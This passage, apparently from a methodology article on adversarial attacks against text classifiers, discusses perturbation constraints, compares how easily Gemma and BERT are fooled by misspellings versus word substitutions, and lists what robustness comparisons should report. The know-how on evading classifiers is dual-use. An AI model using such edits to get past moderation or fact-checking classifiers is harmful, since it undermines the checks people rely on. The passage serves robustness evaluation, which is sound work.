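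Much of the disagreement comes from treating several requirements as one. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) lists four that Morris and colleagues distinguish:

- **Semantics:** the meaning stays the same.
- **Grammaticality:** the changes introduce no grammatical errors.
- **Overlap:** the characters of the new text stay close to those of the original.
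- **Non-suspicion:** nothing looks out of place, such as a Shakespearean word in a modern academic paper.

Chen and colleagues' argument is a good reason to relax the last three, but an attack must still preserve the part of the meaning that determines the label. An insult with a misspelled word is still an insult. If the changes make a favourable review unfavourable, however, a sentiment classifier that changes its label is correct, and the attack has not evaded it.

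Which architecture looks weaker also depends on how subtle the edits must be. In BODEGA's fact-checking task, the larger Gemma was far harder to fool than BERT with misspellings but slightly easier to fool with word replacements, so BERT would look more robust in a study that allowed only fluent synonyms, and Gemma in one that allowed only misspellings.

### What to report when comparing architectures

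A comparison across architectures should include:

- each target's clean accuracy on the texts under attack, and the number of correct answers that the attack flipped;
- the query budget, the number of queries used and the number of finished texts the attacker could submit;
- one limit on changed words for every attack, and the average share changed for each target;
- for transfer, the success rate on the source, the target's errors on the same texts before the attack, and any architecture, pre-training or tokenization that the two models share;
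- results for more than one attack and more than one trained copy of each architecture;
- the share of successful texts, for each target, that readers give their original label without seeing the original, with unaltered texts as a control.
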